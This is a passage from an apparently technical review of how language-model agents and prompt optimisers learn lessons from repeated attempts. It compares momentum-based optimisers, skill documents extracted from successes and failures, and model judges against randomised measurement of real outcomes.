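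Yan and colleagues apply the idea to the critiques themselves. Each critique's weight falls with every round. The optimiser groups critiques with similar meanings, adds up the weights in each group, and follows the highest-ranked ones. If a critique keeps 80% of its weight per round, for example, three similar critiques from consecutive rounds have a combined weight of 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 = 2.44, which is more than the weight of two new ones that agree with each other. This filters out advice that appears only once, but it strengthens a mistake that the critic makes every time. Testing the revised instructions before choosing among them partly protects against this. The method beat two established optimisers by an average of 1.58 and 3.35 points, though those gains don't isolate the effect of momentum.

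Ding and colleagues carry over measured accuracy instead. Their optimiser keeps a running average of how well each earlier set of instructions did on small batches of test examples, and usually builds on one that scored well. It chooses partly at random so that it doesn't commit too early to a lucky result. This raised the accuracy of TextGrad, a widely used optimiser, from 72.96% to 74.59% across six benchmarks. TextGrad has its own form of momentum, which puts past instructions into the prompt for the next revision. Including more of them did not steadily improve results, and sometimes made them worse.

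### Successes and failures among past attempts

An agent can also draw one lesson from many attempts. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, had six models attempt tasks in five domains. An extractor model listed what had worked or gone wrong in each attempt, then merged the lists into a single skill document. The model that had made the attempts then used the document on new tasks. The skills helped in 75% of 150 combinations of agent, extractor and domain, and did harm in 25%. On ALFWorld, they did harm in 47% of combinations.

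Reading many attempts did not make the extractors agree on what was useful. On spreadsheet tasks, the skill that GPT-5.4 wrote from its own attempts raised its score by 4.3 points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, found something in the same attempts that GPT-5.4 had missed, and the skill it wrote raised GPT-5.4's score by 14.7 points.

This difference did not hold in general. Averaged over the five models that served in both roles, skills that a model wrote from its own attempts added 2.4 points, and skills that another model wrote from those attempts added 2.6. Models seem to differ in how well they extract lessons, but these results don't show that a model is worse than others at learning from its own attempts. They also don't rule out blind spots that all five models share.

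The share of successes in the pool should also matter, because the extractor needs to compare successes with failures. If an agent opens drawers in 80% of its failures but also in 80% of its successes, the habit doesn't distinguish the two. Suppose the extractor has 100 attempts and compares how often a habit appears in each group. The standard error of the difference is at most 10 percentage points with 50 successes, 17 with ten, and 36 with two. A pool of failures alone allows no comparison, so it should be the worst source of lessons, however many failures it contains.

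RetroAgent's critic also invented less when it could compare two attempts with different outcomes. More failures give an extractor more descriptions of what the agent does but don't show which of those actions matter.

### Repeated outcomes and repeated opinions

Pham and colleagues also tested whether a model's judgement could replace the actual outcome in their randomised experiment. On AppWorld, they had the model itself judge whether each practice attempt had reached its goal, and used those judgements to estimate the effect of each block. The lessons chosen this way failed for both Qwen models in the pass-or-fail setting. Rewording the judge's instructions did not fix the problem, and neither did using a different model as the judge.

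Randomisation can cancel some of a judge's bias. Leniency that applies equally to every attempt disappears when the method subtracts one average score from the other, but a bias that depends on the lesson remains. For example, a lesson to always give an answer may make the agent's attempts look more complete to the judge, even when answering makes them fail.

Giving a model the outcomes and letting it choose the lessons is not enough either. Pham and colleagues gave a model real results and had it select lessons from a fixed playbook. Over three settings, its selections averaged 26.6, while lessons selected using the randomised experiment on the same playbooks averaged 37.4.

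Repetition therefore helps most when each repeat brings a new outcome, and much less when the same model gives its opinion again. FAULT also uses accumulated outcomes to weigh errors, and Anti-Persistence uses them to score its options, though neither method assigns behaviour at random. Repeated opinions can average out random errors and identify a model's most common explanation, but they can't show whether that explanation is right.

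Even repeated outcomes show only which lessons work on the tasks tested. The false rule against answering "unknown" would seem to work if most of the test puzzles had definite answers, then fail on a set where many did not. Averaging also requires an agent to attempt tasks hundreds of times, which is impractical when each attempt is expensive or can't be undone.
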